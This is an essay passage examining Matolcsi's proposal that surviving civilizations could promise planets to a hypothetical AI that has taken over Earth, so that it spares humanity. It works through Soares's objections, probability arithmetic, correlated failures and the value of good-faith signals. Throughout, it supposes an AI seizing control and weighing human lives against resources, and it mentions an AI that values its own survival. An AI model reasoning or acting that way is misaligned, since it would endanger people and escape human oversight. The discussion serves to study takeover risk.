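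How much this matters depends on what the AI gives up by sparing Earth. If it gives up only one planet, the bargain can be worth taking even at very bad odds. Suppose that one civilization succeeds for every quadrillion (10¹⁵) that fail, and that there is a 10% chance the successful one keeps its promise. It would have to offer about 10¹⁶ planets, roughly the number in 100,000 galaxies like ours. Matolcsi cites figures from the philosopher Toby Ord that imply about 15 billion galaxies are within reach, so the offer would be less than a hundred-thousandth of the planets within reach.

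However, leaving people alive might also delay the AI's expansion into space, and every year some galaxies move permanently out of reach. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one hundred-millionth of everything it could otherwise reach. If the loss is that large, a civilization that succeeds less than once in 100 million attempts could not make up for it even by giving the AI everything it has. He concedes that the bargain becomes difficult if the odds of success are one in a billion.

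Soares also argued that survivors could not work out which of countless possible AIs had killed their counterparts, so they would waste most of what they gave on AIs that never existed. Matolcsi answered with a simpler case involving two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants corkscrews. One is in a simulation and will receive ten planets if it gives up one, while the other is in the real world and will receive nothing. If neither can tell which situation it is in, both should give up a planet, even though the people running the simulation never copied the real AI. Soares eventually withdrew his argument, but still expects that any rescue would more likely come from aliens who buy copies of human minds for their own reasons.

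### If history could easily have gone differently

Matolcsi's argument relies on history depending on accidents, because otherwise there may be almost no successful civilizations to make the offer. But accidents that determine whether a civilization survives could also determine whether it keeps its promise, so the more history depends on them, the harder it is to predict what any particular civilization will do.

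The AI needs to estimate only what share of successful civilizations will pay. This is easier than forecasting any particular one, because accidents that push some towards paying and others away from it will partly cancel. If the share is 30%, the AI can act on that without knowing which civilizations will pay. Its average gain would be the same if every successful civilization were bound to do the same thing and the AI gave a 30% chance to their all paying.

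Evidence about the right civilizations is harder to find. Soares points out that people in branches that separated from ours recently would care most about us, because they would feel they were rescuing themselves. But nearly all of those branches fail when ours does. Branches that separated earlier include more successes, but their people are strangers to us and have many other failed civilizations to think about.

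Invented numbers can illustrate which effect is likely to be larger. Suppose that among branches that separated from ours ten years ago, one in a million succeeds and half of those pay. Among branches that separated 200 years ago, one in ten succeeds and 2% of those pay. The older group then contains one payer for every 500 civilizations, and the recent group one for every two million. The AI should therefore put most of its effort into forecasting the older group, although promises people make today are much weaker evidence about that group.

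### One willing payer or a majority

Soares's other objection is that survivors may have better uses for their planets. He suspects that one large civilization is worth more than twice as much as two civilizations half its size. Matolcsi replied that willing people could give from their own shares.

This changes the forecast completely. Suppose that 1,000 people each own enough planets to pay, that they decide independently, and that each has a 1% chance of paying. The chance that nobody pays is

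0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

so it is 99.996% likely that somebody does. If the same 1,000 people had to approve the payment by majority vote, it would certainly fail. Both results are easy to predict. The vote would be hard to predict only if opinion were close to evenly divided.

One willing person may not be enough if the promised amount is large. Matolcsi imagines that everyone now alive receives an equal share of the universe. Giving away one hundred-millionth of the total would then take the entire shares of 80 people. If each of eight billion people independently had a one-in-ten-million chance of giving up their share, about 800 would do so, and the chance of fewer than 80 doing so would be negligible.

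These calculations fail when something affects all the potential payers at once. The table shows how much the chance of payment depends on the arrangement.

| Arrangement among the 1,000 people | Chance of payment |
|---|---|
| Anyone may pay, and each independently has a 1% chance of doing so | 99.996% |
| The same, but there is a 30% chance that a government bans such payments | 70% |
| Everyone follows the same argument, which has a 1% chance of favouring payment | 1% |
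| Everyone wants to pay, but anyone may veto it, and each independently has a 1% chance of doing so | 0.004% |

Vetoes of this kind existed in 18th-century Poland, where a single member of parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. During the 30-year reign of Augustus III, only one session produced any laws.

An AI forecasting whether people will pay should therefore focus less on how generous individuals are and more on whether anything could stop all of them from paying. This could happen through a ban, or because people with superintelligent advisers all come to share the same values, and those values count against paying. Matolcsi says that a future in which nobody disagrees, or nobody may act on a disagreement, would not sound very glorious to him, but that does not make such a future less likely.

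Someone who is willing to pay may still have to wait for permission. In 1928 the British banker Gaspard Farrer anonymously gave about £500,000 towards paying off the national debt, on the condition that the money stay invested until it could help to clear the whole debt. The fund never grew large enough to do that, and a court released it only in 2022.

Shared causes also affect whether anyone survives to keep the promise. One commenter imagined three planets, each with a 50% chance of losing control to an AI, agreeing in advance that any planet that succeeds will spend resources to save the others. If their fates are independent, at least one succeeds 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). If all three face the same technical problem and it is either easy or impossible, the chance that at least one succeeds stays at 50%. Soares thinks failures are strongly correlated in this way. He adds that competent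 civilizations would not want to join such a scheme with incompetent ones, just as healthy people would not share an insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a tumour.

### What a sign of good faith is worth

The AI can also look for evidence that a civilization means what it says. Suppose that 30% of civilizations that make such a promise keep it, and that some sign of good faith, such as an early law that sets planets aside, appears in 80% of those that keep it and 20% of those that break it. Out of 1,000 civilizations:

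- 300 keep the promise, and 240 of them show the sign.
- 700 break it, and 140 of them show the sign.

Of the 380 civilizations that show the sign, 240 (63%) keep their promise, compared with only 60 (9.7%) of the 620 that do not show it. With even odds of being in a simulation and a payment of ten planets, the AI should rely on the first group's promises but not the second's, which fall just short of being reliable enough.

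The 30% is the least well-supported figure, since nobody has a record of comparable promises. But the AI does not need to know it precisely. Even if only 3% of civilizations kept such promises, the sign would raise the chance that this one is kept to 11%, slightly above the threshold.

It matters more that the sign be hard to copy for civilizations that intend to break the promise. If 70% of them showed it instead of 20%, the chance that a civilization showing it would keep its promise would be only 33%, hardly more than before seeing the sign. Matolcsi wrote his post mainly to give a future AI evidence that people would keep such a promise, and he asked others to add similar promises in the comments. These are weak signs, because a comment is easy to write and its writer may feel differently once the danger has passed.

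Matolcsi foresees this change of heart in himself. After a million safe years, the trade might look to him like a waste of ten good planets, and he wants his present self to be able to insist on it anyway. A commenter compared him to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up, a vow the adult will ignore. Matolcsi answered that the adult might well honour the vow if the child had asked for only one hundred-millionth of his money. The commenter was not convinced, because a small sum means little to a rich person today, but people in the far future might value each additional planet as much as the one before.

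After others warned him that unconditional commitments could expose people to blackmail, Matolcsi promised to support the plan only if no serious new objection turns up. This condition is sensible, but it means the AI must also predict whether someone will find such an objection. If he would support the plan 80% of the time when there is no new objection, and there is a 50% chance that someone finds one, the chance that he supports it falls to 40%.

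### When doubt only lowers the price

In the simplest case, doubt about a promise lowers its value in proportion to the chance that it will be broken. To an AI that values each planet equally, a promise of ten planets is worth eight if the chance of delivery is 80%, and two if it is 20%. People whom the AI trusts less can make up for it by offering more. The source of the doubt makes no difference. If the AI thinks the chance of delivery is equally likely to be 0% or 40%, it should act as if the chance were 20%, whether or not better data could have settled the question.

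Soares accepts a version of this calculation. If humanity survives in one out of X histories and offers 1/Y of its universe, he says, the offer is worth something as long as 1/(XY) of a universe is more than it costs the AI to spare people. Adding the chance of payment, q, gives

q ÷ (XY) > cost.

One commenter suggested that evolved life might control 1% of everything and be willing to give the AI a millionth of that share, or one hundred-millionth of everything. Matolcsi thinks the AI would lose at most the same fraction from a year's delay. If it lost that much, it would need to be certain of receiving what was promised. If survivors offered ten times as much, a chance just above 10% would be enough.

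But people may be less likely to keep a larger promise. Suppose they would keep a promise of 10 planets 40% of the time, 100 planets 5% of the time, and 1,000 planets 0.1% of the time. These promises are worth 4, 5 and 1 planets on average. If the AI would give up more than five planets' worth by sparing Earth, its doubt rules out all three offers, rather than just raising the number of planets people must promise.

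Doubt also counts against a promise when waiting would resolve it, as when an unsure lender can ask for a borrower's accounts before deciding. Under Matolcsi's terms the AI cannot wait, because it has to commit early. Doubt matters more when the AI has to give up something essential to its goals. Matolcsi suggests asking an AI that cares mainly about its own survival to hand power to a successor that shares human goals. Such an AI would need to be much surer of the promise than one that gives up a single planet and keeps the rest of the universe.

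Rival offers also raise the required chance. An AI that has already taken over a universe could run its own simulations and reward young AIs for ignoring humans. Matolcsi expects humans to offer more than it would, because some of them would give up far more than one planet for Earth, while an AI that values all planets equally would not.

Very small probabilities create a different problem. One commenter objected that an AI persuaded by this kind of argument would fall for any swindler who promised it enough, and so would never take over the world. Defenders reply that the bargain is a real trade that leaves the AI better off on average. That reply is reasonable when the AI has a 10% or 30% chance of getting what it was promised, but much weaker when the size of the promise has to make up for a one-in-a-billion chance. If the AI's methods get one in a hundred questions of this kind badly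 wrong, it has little reason to trust them to distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance from zero.
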